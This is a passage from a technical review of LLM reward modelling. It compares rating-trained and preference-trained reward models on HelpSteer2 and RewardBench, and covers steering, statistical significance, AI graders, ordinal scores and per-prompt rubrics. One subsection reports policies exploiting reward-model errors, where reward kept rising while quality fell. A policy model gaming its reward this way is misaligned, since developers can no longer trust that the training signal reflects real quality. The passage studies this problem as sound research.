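| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 had the highest MT Bench score of the methods the team tried, including PPO, which scored 8.13. But the team also used MT Bench to choose which saved versions of the models to keep, so that score is likely inflated. On the other three tests, SteerLM 2.0 scored slightly below the model without attribute labels, though the differences on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard are within the margin of error. Apart from average length, the tests measured general quality and not whether responses had the requested attribute levels, so they provide little evidence of whether the method achieves its main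 purpose.

### Steering to individual preferences

Attribute scores also let developers serve users with different priorities, for example by changing the weights. *UniARM* (2026) describes a reward model that takes a user's mix of priorities as an input and scores a response piece by piece as a language model writes it. The language model stays frozen, so a new mix needs no retraining. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) considers users whose priorities differ from those in training. Its experiment trains a small language model on equal mixes of two ArmoRM scores, then tests it on five scores, three of which were not used in training.

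Another way is to set a target level for each attribute. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, turned HelpSteer2 into a test of this. A language model predicts the attribute scores of both responses to a prompt, and the system picks the response whose scores are closest to the user's target, measured by

$$d(y) = \sqrt{\sum_k \big(s_k(y) - t_k\big)^2}$$

where $t_k$ is the target for attribute $k$. In HelpSteer2's yes/no example, the answer "No" has scores of 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0, and the full sentence has 3, 4, 4, 1 and 2. For a user who wants top marks on the first three attributes and the simplest, shortest answer, "No" is a perfect match and the sentence is 2.45 away. For a user who wants the same top marks with a complexity of 1 and average length, the sentence is 1 away and "No" is 2.24 away.

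With five attributes and five levels each, there are 3,125 possible targets. A choice counts as correct if the human ratings also put that response closer to the target, so guessing gets about 50%. Across all targets, Adams and colleagues reached 55.2% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 56.0% with a 7-billion-parameter one. On a sample of 50 targets, a 70-billion-parameter model reached 68.4%, compared with 57.2% when the researchers described the target in the prompt and let the model choose directly. Ordinary reward models did no better than guessing on average because they favor the same response whatever the target.

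The targets are combinations of numbers rather than actual users' wishes, and many are implausible, such as an incorrect and unhelpful answer in expert language. Others combine high helpfulness with low correctness, which few HelpSteer2 responses could match. The distance formula also weights every attribute equally, so a user who cares far more about correctness than length would still need a set of weights.

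## Matched comparisons of rating-trained and preference-trained reward models

An absolute scale helps with some uses of a reward model, but developers usually want to know first which kind of label produces more accurate rankings. Comparing published models doesn't answer this well because they also differ in their prompts, responses and base models. HelpSteer2 has ratings and HelpSteer2-Preference has preferences for the same prompts and responses, and two teams have used them to compare the two kinds of label directly. Ratings and preferences gave nearly equal results with a 70-billion-parameter model, but ratings did much better with models of up to about 10 billion parameters.

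### Two losses that use preference strength

The basic Bradley–Terry loss ignores preference strength, so Wang and colleagues also tested two losses that use it. Let $d = r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)$ be the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and let $m$ be the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The three losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{regular}} = -\log\sigma(d) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(d-m) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(d)$$

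Meta introduced the margin loss for Llama 2, and Wang and colleagues devised the scaled one.

In the blue-light example, the model scored the better summary 1.2 and the worse one 0.2, so the gap is 1. The annotator's verdict is "much better", so $m = 3$. The regular loss is 0.31, the margin loss is $-\log\sigma(1-3) \approx 2.13$, and the scaled loss is $3 \times 0.31 \approx 0.94$. The table gives the losses for the same verdict at three different gaps:

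| Gap between the scores | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (wrong order) | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |

At a gap of 3, the regular and scaled losses are close to zero, but the margin loss is still 0.69, so training with it continues to widen the gap. The margin loss treats one step of preference strength as one unit of score, though nothing in the annotators' instructions supports this. The scaled loss assumes only that clearer differences deserve more weight, and has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times. Wang and colleagues add that annotators probably make most of their mistakes on slight preferences, which the scaled loss weights least.

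They also suggest that a high margin loss on a correctly ranked pair could lead the model away from the correct answer. The loss on that pair cannot do this on its own, because its gradient always raises the score of the response the annotator chose relative to the other. It could do harm only by dominating an update at the expense of other pairs.

### Results with Llama 3.1 70B

Wang and colleagues trained every model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Some of the Bradley–Terry models started directly from this language model, while others started from the regression model that had already learned to predict helpfulness. The table gives their RewardBench scores:

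| Reward model | Average | Chat | Chat hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Regular Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regular, after regression | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
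| Margin, after regression | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Scaled, after regression | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Scaled, after regression, extrapolated | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

For the last row, the team used ExPO, a method that moves a model's weights further in the direction they changed during a stage of training. In this case, that stage was the training that turned the regression model into the scaled Bradley–Terry model. The resulting model scored highest among more than 140 models on the RewardBench leaderboard on 1 October 2024.

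Regression and the scaled loss are 0.3 points apart. The regular loss, which ignores preference strength, scores 1.5 points below regression. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as training uses all the information in them.

The preference data also include annotators' written reasons, so the team trained more models to read both responses together and write a verdict. Training on the full reasons gave a score of 88.1 and training on the verdict alone gave 90.0, both below every model in the table.

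### Which gaps exceed the sampling error

RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, and a different sample of prompts would give slightly different scores. For a model with 93% accuracy, the standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{2985}} \approx 0.0047$$

or half a percentage point. The true figure is slightly higher, because the average gives the four sections equal weight although they differ in size.

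When two models answer the same prompts, some of this sampling error cancels. The amount depends on the share of prompts that only one model gets right, which can't be calculated from the published scores. If each model is wrong on 7% of prompts and half of each model's errors are on prompts the other also gets wrong, then only one model is right on 7% of prompts. The standard error of the difference is then $\sqrt{0.07/2985}$, or about 0.5 points, and a gap needs to be about 1 point to be statistically significant at the 95% level. If the models' errors were unrelated, the gap would need to be about 1.3 points.

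| Comparison | Gap | Larger than sampling error? |
|---|---|---|
| Regression over regular or margin Bradley–Terry | 1.5 | Yes |
| Scaled over regular Bradley–Terry | 1.2 | Only if the models share many errors |
| Regression over scaled Bradley–Terry | 0.3 | No |
| Scaled after regression, over regression alone | 0.7 | No |
| Extrapolated model over regression alone | 1.1 | Only if the models share many errors |
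| Extrapolated model over the same model before extrapolation | 0.4 | No |

The 1.1-point gap is even weaker evidence because the team tried 28 extrapolation factors before settling on 1.52. None of these estimates includes variation between training runs, and including it would raise the thresholds further.

### Do the two kinds of label complement each other?

Wang and colleagues say in their conference slides that regression and Bradley–Terry models perform similarly but complement each other.

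Training on ratings first helps preference training. All three Bradley–Terry models scored 1.0 to 1.5 points higher when they started from the regression model. A reward model built directly from a language model starts with an untrained output layer and therefore a high loss, whereas the regression model already distinguishes good responses from bad ones.

The evidence is weaker for the other claim, that preferences improve a model already trained on ratings. The regression model scored 93.0. After further training on preferences, it scored 92.7 with the regular loss, 93.0 with the margin loss and 93.7 with the scaled loss. Only the scaled loss improved the score, and that gain is within the sampling error.

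As a control for this effect, Wang and colleagues converted the HelpSteer2 ratings into pairs and gave the regression model the same scaled training on them. It scored 92.9. The converted pairs added nothing, as expected, since they repeat information the regression model was already trained on. Training on the collected preferences gave 93.7, perhaps because they can separate responses with equal ratings. This fits the idea that preferences contain extra information, but the difference is too small to confirm it.

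The team also tried the reverse order, training a model on preferences first and helpfulness ratings second. It scored 92.2, lower than regression alone. The Bradley–Terry model's scores lay far outside the 0–4 scale, so regression began with very large errors that may have damaged what the model had learned. The result therefore doesn't show that ratings add nothing to preferences. Rescaling the scores or fitting a new output layer before regression would make the test fairer.

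### Forty smaller models

Ahrabian and colleagues made the same comparison with their 40 base models, the smallest of which has half a billion parameters. They trained each model once on HelpSteer2's five ratings and once on HelpSteer2-Preference with the regular Bradley–Terry loss, trying ten learning rates for each method. Regression scored higher on RewardBench for 37 of the 40 models. Its average score was 75.6, against 62.6 for Bradley–Terry. Some individual results were:

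| Base model | Regression | Bradley–Terry | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.1 | 72.3 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.5 | 76.1 | 10.4 |
| Falcon3 10B | 85.9 | 57.7 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 | 68.7 | 14.5 |
| Phi-3 small (7B) | 72.4 | 74.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 59.0 | 61.6 | −2.6 |

These gaps are many times the sampling error. To reconcile them with NVIDIA's result, Ahrabian and colleagues state that the gap is much smaller for stronger models, such as Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and could disappear at 70 billion parameters.

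Their own results do not support this. The average gap is 5.2 points for the 12 models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, 16.9 points for the seven between 3 and 6 billion, and 16.3 points for the 21 larger ones. The gap for Gemma 2 9B is above the overall average of 13.1. Falcon3 10B has the third-best regression score and the widest gap. Gaps look smaller among the models with the highest Bradley–Terry scores, but picking models by that score automatically favors small gaps.

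The gap is narrowest for the smallest models, probably because neither method worked well on them. A model with half a billion parameters scores about 60 when trained on either type of label.

### Why the two studies disagree

Many of the Bradley–Terry models in the 40-model study seem to have failed to train properly. Fourteen scored below 60, when random guessing would score 50. The one built on Falcon3 7B scored 50.6 on the chat section, the easiest in RewardBench, while the regression version scored 96.6. Bradley–Terry models of about this size can score much higher. The one that ArmoRM started from, trained from Llama 3 8B on different preference data, scored 84.7, whereas Ahrabian and colleagues got 60.9 from the same base model. They report much more overfitting and instability with Bradley–Terry training.

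The choice of loss explains only a little of the disagreement. Ahrabian and colleagues used the regular version of the loss, which also trailed regression at 70 billion parameters, but by 1.5 points rather than 13.

How each team chose its final models may matter more. Ahrabian and colleagues picked the saved version of each Bradley–Terry model that was most accurate on the validation pairs. HelpSteer2-Preference has only 352 of these, so an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 2.3 points, and the choice between similar versions is partly luck. Wang and colleagues tested several saved versions on RewardBench itself and reported the best score. For each learning rate, they tested the last version and the three with the lowest validation loss, so with three learning rates, a reported score could be the best of 12.

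Picking a checkpoint by its score on the test benchmark inflates the results of both methods, but it probably helps an unstable method more, because a single good checkpoint is enough to give it a high score. In a preference run at NVIDIA that lasted about 53 updates, the team saved a checkpoint every ten updates, so there were only about five, and it tested most of them.

Regression results can also depend on implementation. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the joint model for ratings and preferences, trained ordinary regression models on HelpSteer2 for comparison. These scored 55.8 with Gemma 2B and 66.0 with Mistral 7B, while Ahrabian and colleagues got 64.6 and 77.6 from the same base models and ratings. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues averaged the five attributes, which rewards verbosity, while Ahrabian and colleagues searched for the weights that worked best on the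 validation preferences. This search means their regression models made some use of preference labels.

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite ranking with Gemma 2B. A Bradley–Terry model trained on 40,000 pairs from another dataset scored 64.2, well above their regression model. With Mistral, their joint model scored 79.9, compared with 66.0 for the regression model. The joint model's score is only 2.3 points higher than the one Ahrabian and colleagues achieved with ratings and tuned weights.

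### What "matched" leaves unmatched

Using the same prompts and responses removes the largest source of confusion, but the two methods still received different amounts of training. The table shows the difference in NVIDIA's experiment, where a node-hour is an hour on a machine with eight GPUs:

| | Ratings | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | About 20,300 responses | 6,766 pairs |
| Passes over the data | 2 | 1 |
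| Updates | About 320 | About 53 |
| Computing time | 24 node-hours | 8 node-hours |

The disagreement filters removed about a third of the pairs from the preference data, so those pairs were used only for regression. Adding them back would not make the comparison fairer, because many have no winner, which the Bradley–Terry loss requires.

Wang and colleagues limited preference training to one pass because a second pass greatly increased the validation loss and lowered the RewardBench score. Malik and colleagues also trained Bradley–Terry models, but on larger datasets, and eight of their 18 best models were trained for two passes. Models trained on a larger preference dataset might therefore benefit from more training than those trained on HelpSteer2-Preference.

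The ratings and preferences are also not independent, because the same annotators rated both responses before choosing between them. People who only compared the responses might choose less carefully or judge different qualities, so a developer who collects only preferences may get different results.

The experiment also did not match labeling costs, since each pair needs two helpfulness ratings but only one preference label. Comparing the methods at equal cost would require more pairs for the preference-trained model or fewer ratings for the rating-trained one.

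### Comparing the losses on the same numerical labels

One way to separate the labels from the training method is to keep the labels and change only the loss. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, compared ordinary regression with a version that predicts the difference between two responses' ratings. For responses with ratings $s_1$ and $s_2$ and predictions $\hat{s}_1$ and $\hat{s}_2$, the second loss is

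$$\big((\hat{s}_1-\hat{s}_2)-(s_1-s_2)\big)^2$$

Like the Bradley–Terry loss, it ignores any prompt offset. This is an advantage when the ratings vary between prompts for reasons the model cannot represent. Suppose a very simple model scores responses only by their length in paragraphs, and the ratings are:

| | Length | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, first response | 1 | 3 |
| Easy prompt, second response | 2 | 4 |
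| Hard prompt, first response | 3 | 0 |
| Hard prompt, second response | 4 | 1 |

Within each prompt, the longer response is one point better, but the best-fitting line across all four responses falls by one point per extra paragraph because the responses to the hard prompt are longer and worse. Ordinary regression would therefore score the worse response higher for both prompts, while a model trained on differences would score the better one higher.

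A model that can recognize the hard prompt does not have this problem and may benefit from the absolute ratings. If most responses to a prompt are about equally good, their differences contain little information, but their ratings still show what good and bad responses look like across prompts. Lee and colleagues proved error bounds that reflect this trade-off for models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features. Training on differences removes the bias caused by the prompt offset but can make the estimates more variable, so neither loss is always better. In their simulations, regression did better without an offset, and training on differences overtook it as the offset grew.

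They also ran an experiment with language model responses, using Llama 3.2 3B to generate 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, some of them from HelpSteer2. They took numerical labels from existing reward models. They then fitted simple linear scorers with each loss, using between 2 and 512 labelled responses per prompt, and measured how far the response each scorer chose fell short of the best available.

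With 64 or more labelled responses per prompt, training on differences led to better choices for all three reward models that supplied labels. With 512, it reduced the shortfall by 10% to 24%. With fewer than 64, the advantage was not consistent, so this result is not a reason to expect a pairwise loss to do better on data like HelpSteer2, which has only two responses per prompt. However, human ratings are noisier than the reward-model scores used here, and training a large reward model adjusts all its parameters, not just a linear layer as in this experiment.

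### Effects on trained language models

A more accurate reward model is useful only if it leads to better responses. Wang and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1 70B Instruct in several ways, with an AI judge grading the results:

| Training method | Source of the labels or reward | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 55.7 | 38.1 | 8.22 |
| Direct preference optimization | Collected preferences | 52.8 | 40.4 | 8.66 |
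| Direct preference optimization | Ratings converted to pairs | 47.7 | 32.6 | 8.61 |
| PPO | Best preference-trained reward model | 58.6 | 43.8 | 8.74 |
| PPO | Older regression reward model | 49.3 | 38.2 | 8.71 |

The two rows for direct preference optimization are the cleaner comparison because they use the same base model, loss and hyperparameter search. The model trained on collected preferences scored 5.1 points higher on Arena Hard and 7.8 points higher on AlpacaEval than the model trained on ratings converted to preferences. These gaps are about 2.6 and 3.6 times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to come from random variation in the judge or the choice of prompts. The two models are nearly equal on MT Bench, which the team also used to choose checkpoints.

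Training on either dataset lowered the starting model's Arena Hard score, one slightly and the other more. The comparison also does not test regression on ratings, because direct preference optimization needs pairs and the ratings had to be converted into them.

Some of the advantage may come from filtering. In 7.4% of samples, annotators' preferences averaged to roughly zero even though the helpfulness ratings differed. Converting the ratings to preferences turns these samples into pairs with a winner, while the filter for collected preferences removes them.

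The choice of loss made little difference to policies trained with direct preference optimization, which scored 52.8 on Arena Hard with the regular loss, 52.6 with the margin loss and 52.9 with the scaled loss.

The PPO comparison shows a wider gap, 58.6 against 49.3, but it says much less about the labels because several other things changed:

- The preference-trained reward model came from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and the regression model from the older Llama 3 70B. Their RewardBench scores were 94.1 and 88.8.
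- The first reward model had the same starting point as the policy, and the second did not. A mismatch of this kind can sharply reduce the benefit of PPO, as Malik and colleagues found.
- The policy trained with the first reward model had two rounds of PPO. The other had only one, because a second round did not help.
- The "preference-trained" model had itself started from a regression model, so it had learned from ratings as well.

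NVIDIA had already trained a reward model on helpfulness ratings alone, using the same newer base model, and it scored 93.0. A fair test would need a policy trained against this reward model, but the published results do not include one.

### Evidence from newer benchmarks

Small differences on RewardBench may reflect the source of a model's labels rather than their format. NVIDIA's best model scored 85.7 on the chat-hard section, while Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a preference-trained model from Skywork, scored 91.4. Wang and colleagues split that section by the source of its correct answers. The models were within 2.2 points on the three subsets that people had labelled, but NVIDIA's model was 10.8 to 19.2 points behind on the three that used GPT-4's judgments. Skywork's training data included GPT-4 judgments, which probably helped its model agree with GPT-4 on those subsets.

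RewardBench 2 avoids relying on a single model's preferences, but it has not settled the question of ratings against preferences. Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100 reward models, but all those they trained themselves were Bradley–Terry models, so they had no matched pair. The nearest comparison uses two public models that predict distributions of attribute ratings:

| Reward model | Main type of output | RewardBench 2 average | Ties section |
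|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Rating quantiles | 76.7 | 83.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Bradley–Terry score | 75.8 | 82.6 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Ratings with uncertainty | 73.9 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Bradley–Terry score | 73.1 | 74.1 |

The rating-based models lead by less than a point, and the training data differ. A later Skywork model, also trained on preferences and the same size as the last two, has the highest score in the table, 84.1. The gain from Skywork's newer training recipe is more than ten times the gap between the two types of model.

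Each prompt in the ties section, such as a request to name a color of the rainbow, has several equally good answers. A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the spread among the correct answers should be smaller than the gap between correct and incorrect. The differences in the table are only 0.6 and 2.4 points, on 102 prompts, even though regression can learn from tied ratings and might be expected to give rating-based models an advantage. A 70-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model that Malik and colleagues trained scored 88.3, so preference training does not prevent good performance on ties.

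Even a reliable lead of a point or two might not matter in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models. Among those that suited the policy, models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced similarly good policies. Accuracy mattered more for best-of-N sampling. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average result of choosing the best of 16 responses.

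### Which reward is easier to exploit?

Accuracy on fixed responses does not show how a reward model behaves when a policy is trained against it and can exploit its errors. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' tests of the joint model, in which a larger reward model replaced human judges. On prompts from the same source as the training data, the policy trained against an ordinary Bradley–Terry model improved slowly at first and then got worse, even as its reward from that model kept rising. The policy trained against the joint model kept improving.

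A similar pattern appeared when the reward models chose the best of up to 405 responses. With a Bradley–Terry model built on Gemma 2B, the chosen responses got worse as the number of candidates grew. With Mistral 7B and prompts from a different source, however, the Bradley–Terry model showed no clear sign of exploitation.

These experiments suggest that adding ratings can make a preference-trained model harder to exploit. They do not show that ratings alone would be safer, because none of the main experiments optimized against a regression model by itself. The joint model also learned from more data than the Bradley–Terry model, so the benefit may come partly from the additional responses.

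None of the studies above includes a matched test of exploitability. Regression scores usually stay near the 0–4 range, which limits how much a policy can gain from an error, but a linear output layer does not enforce that range on unusual responses. The spread of scores also changes the effect of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If one reward model's scores are spread five times as widely as another's, the same penalty weight restrains the policy only a fifth as much. A fair experiment would therefore have to compare policies that had moved equally far from the reference model, not policies trained with the same penalty weight.

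## Absolute scores without human ratings

A developer who can't run an annotation project as large as HelpSteer2's can get absolute scores by having an AI model write the ratings, by learning a fixed scale from preferences, or by having a model grade each response against a rubric specific to its prompt.

### Ratings written by an AI model

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, had GPT-4 rate 255,864 responses, about 12 times as many as HelpSteer2 contains. They built the dataset in four steps:

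1. They collected 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets.
2. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, and each model wrote a response.
3. They showed GPT-4 the prompt with all four responses and asked it to score each one from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Honesty here means expressing uncertainty where it is due. GPT-4 received a description of every level and had to give a reason for each score.
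4. In separate requests, GPT-4 wrote a critique and an overall rating for each response on its own.

Developers mostly convert these absolute ratings into pairs for training. Cui and colleagues averaged each response's four scores and preferred the response with the higher average. Each prompt's four responses form six pairs, which would give about 384,000 pairs in total, but the dataset has 340,025. The missing 11% are presumably ties. Many later projects use a "binarized" version with one chosen and one rejected response per prompt.

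The original ratings lean towards the top of the scale, so *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) used only the rejected responses to test how well models predict the ratings.

A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on the converted pairs predicted human preferences with an average accuracy of 66.8% on four datasets. The best earlier open model with results on all four scored 60.1%. Adding human preference data raised the new model's score to 71.0%.

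Cui and colleagues also replaced the four attribute scores with GPT-4's overall rating. Accuracy fell from 65.2% to 62.0% on one of the four datasets and changed by at most one point on the others. They suggest that separate attributes are more precise, or that scoring four responses together keeps GPT-4's ratings consistent. The experiment changed both factors at once, so it can't show which explanation is right.

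A reward model trained on AI judgments can also inherit the grader's tastes, as Skywork's model probably did from GPT-4.

Licences can also limit the use of model-generated ratings. Companies such as OpenAI restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models. NVIDIA's team cited such restrictions on commercial use as a reason for collecting HelpSteer2's ratings from people. Developers can avoid these restrictions by using a grader whose licence allows this use, as the licences of many open-weight models do.

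Some newer projects combine several graders and have people check the result. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reward model that follows a principle stated in words, such as a preference for concise language without jargon. For its benchmark, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google each scored the responses from 1 to 5 and ranked them. An algorithm then found the longest ranking in which each pair's order had the support of at least three of the four graders.

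Two people checked each ranking, and the team kept the 1,002 that both accepted. The checkers agreed 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. If they were equally strict, these figures imply that each rejected about 15% of the rankings, so human checks were still necessary despite agreement among AI graders.

### Do AI graders do better with one response or two?

An AI grader can score a single response or compare two. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses typical instructions for both formats. The grader returns a whole number from 0 to 100 for a single response, while for a pair it chooses A, B or a tie and states its confidence.

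Some evidence favors absolute scores. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave responses features that appeal to AI graders but don't improve quality. These features flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores. Part of this difference may come from the scale, because a small bias can reverse a close comparison without moving a response to a different score.

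In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave paired responses nearly the same scores, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points on a 10-point scale. If the same models had to choose between the responses, they often picked a different winner when asked again. These results are a good reason to allow ties, but they are weaker evidence for using ratings, since no format can reliably separate responses of equal quality.

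Other results favor comparison. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to judge videos of robots at work. The models matched human experts' rankings better when they compared videos than when they scored each one from 1 to 5. In the training data, the scores put about 20% of the pairs in the opposite order to the direct comparisons.

The team therefore corrected the scores to fit the comparisons. In their example, four videos have scores of 2, 1, 5 and 3, but the comparisons rank them, from worst to best, as the second, fourth, first and third. In that order the scores are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The 3 and the 2 are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, rounded up to 3, which gives corrected scores of 1, 3, 3 and 5.

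This correction eliminates all reversed pairs by construction, but some of them become ties. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the corrected data scored 77.96% on the team's benchmark, almost the same as the 78.09% scored by GPT-5-mini, which had supplied the labels.

These findings are compatible because Tripathi and colleagues measured how well graders resist irrelevant features, while the robot study measured how well they agree with people. A grader can do well on one and badly on the other. A comparison may help a grader notice small differences, whether or not they matter.

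Comparing every pair also becomes expensive as the number of responses grows. *SCAN* (2025), which describes a system for evaluating language models, cites earlier findings that comparisons are more reliable but rejects them because of this cost. Developers have found cheaper ways to compare:

- *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open language models, arranges 16 responses in a circle and compares each with the next. This takes 16 comparisons instead of 120, and each response appears once in first position and once in second.
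- *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), from the shopping company Shopee, compares each response with a reference answer when one is available. A response earns a reward of 1 if it is at least as good as the reference and 0 if it is worse.

The second method gives each prompt a fixed zero point, but its level depends on the quality of the reference. A poor response can get a 1 if the reference is also poor.

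### Learning a nine-point scale from preferences

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains a model on preference pairs but has it return scores between 1 and 9. The method works as follows:

1. The model reads a prompt and one response, with instructions to give a score. The instructions define 1–3 as bad, 4–6 as normal and 7–9 as good.
2. The model assigns a probability to each digit from 1 to 9 as the next piece of text. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are the probabilities of the nine scores, so the model needs no new output layer.
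3. For each preference pair, training computes the probability that the chosen response gets a higher score than the rejected one:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_c(s) \sum_{t=1}^{s-1} p_r(t)$$

4. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.
5. After training, the reward for a response is its average score under the predicted probabilities.

Here $p_c(s)$ is the probability that the chosen response scores $s$, and $p_r(t)$ is the probability that the rejected one scores $t$. Suppose the chosen response has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5, while the rejected one has equal chances of a 6 and a 3. A 7 beats both possible scores and a 5 beats only the 3, so the probability that the chosen response scores higher is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The loss is 0.22, and the two rewards are 6.2 and 4.5.

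Using a nine-point scale doesn't by itself make the scores absolute. The loss is zero when the model is certain that the preferred response scores 9 and the other 8, but also when it is certain that they score 2 and 1. Any information about the absolute level must therefore come from what the language model already associates with the instructions and the digits.

The researchers therefore label some of the responses good, normal or bad. If the chosen response is good and the rejected one is normal, a simple version of the method counts only outcomes in which the chosen response scores 7–9 and the rejected one 4–6. The chosen response already scores higher in all these outcomes, so training no longer pushes the scores apart within those ranges. The final version counts a wider set of outcomes, so training pushes them apart again.

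These labels are ratings on a three-level scale, so the method still needs absolute ratings, though fewer of them. For general prompts, the researchers averaged scores from GPT-4o and converted the averages into levels, then marked wrong answers to mathematics and coding problems as bad. For role-play conversations, six human experts chose the levels, and the researchers accepted a label only if at least two experts agreed on it.

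The paper's worked examples show what the scale adds. All the scores in this table come from reward models built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

| Response | Bradley–Terry | Ordinal | Ordinal with quality labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry problem, right answer | 0.03 | 7.04 | 8.06 |
| Geometry problem, wrong answer | −2.70 | 3.63 | 3.13 |
| Exponents question, right answer | −0.96 | 7.85 | 8.03 |
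| Exponents question, wrong answer | −0.39 | 3.84 | 2.05 |
| Grammar question, preferred right answer | 0.24 | 8.08 | 8.81 |
| Grammar question, other right answer | −1.12 | 6.76 | 8.14 |

No threshold on the Bradley–Terry scores separates the right answers from the wrong ones, because the wrong answer about exponents scores higher than two of the right answers. A threshold of 5 separates them for both ordinal models. The researchers picked these examples, but they also tested 100 very good and 100 very bad responses. The ordinal model generally scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below it, and the quality labels moved the scores further towards the ends of the scale. Responses of middling quality would be a harder test.

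The paper's main reported gain, 2.9% to 7.4%, is over other published reward models, which differ from its own in more than the loss function. In the matched test, replacing the ordinal loss with the Bradley–Terry loss lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points.

A second matched test used a 7-billion-parameter model and role-play data with the experts' labels. The scores average four measures of how well each model ranks responses to 500 questions, and random scoring would get 43.9:

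| Training method | Uses quality labels | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | No | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted by quality gap | Yes | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Ordinal | No | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Ordinal | Yes | 65.4 | 70.2 |

Without labels, the ordinal loss beats plain Bradley–Terry by 0.8 and 1.8 points. When both methods use the labels, it leads by 1.2 and 2.3 points.

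Labels from GPT-4o had mixed effects on general benchmarks. With the 32-billion-parameter model, they raised accuracy from 66.1% to 67.3% on PPE Correctness, whose questions have verifiable answers, but lowered it from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. The researchers suspect that the AI labels were too noisy for subjective tasks. Some of the preferences also came from AI ratings, since the training data included the binarized version of UltraFeedback.

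### Criteria written for each prompt

HelpSteer2's annotators applied the same five attributes to every prompt. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, instead have a model write new criteria for each prompt before any response exists. Their system uses no human preferences, no reference answers and no separately trained reward model:

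1. A small model identifies the type of task.
2. GPT-5 writes a list of criteria for the prompt and gives each one a weight. Its instructions ask for criteria that overlap little, that a grader can judge one at a time, and that distinguish between acceptable responses.
3. Another model finds requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, and writes the code to check them.
4. When a response arrives, a grader answers "yes", "part" or "no" for each criterion. These answers count as 1, 0.5 and 0.
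5. The grader also gives the whole response a score from 0 to 10, which the system divides by 10.

The rubric score $s_r$ is the weighted average of the answers, where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $v_i$ is the value of the grader's answer. The final reward combines it with the share of code checks passed, $s_c$, and the overall score, $s_g$:

$$s_r = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i} \qquad\qquad R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2+\alpha}$$

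The constant $\alpha$ sets the influence of the overall score. If a prompt has no requirements that code can check, the formula leaves out $s_c$ and divides by $1+\alpha$.

Suppose a user asks for a five-day surfing itinerary in at most 300 words. The criteria might be surfing every day (weight 3), realistic travel times (weight 2) and advice on hiring a board (weight 1). If the grader answers "yes", "part" and "no", the rubric score is $(3 + 1 + 0)/6 \approx 0.67$. The response keeps to the word limit, so it gets 1 for the code check. Its overall score is 7 out of 10. With $\alpha = 1$, the reward is $(0.67 + 1 + 0.7)/3 \approx 0.79$.

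The two kinds of rubric differ in several ways:

| | HelpSteer2's rubric | Per-prompt rubric |
|---|---|---|
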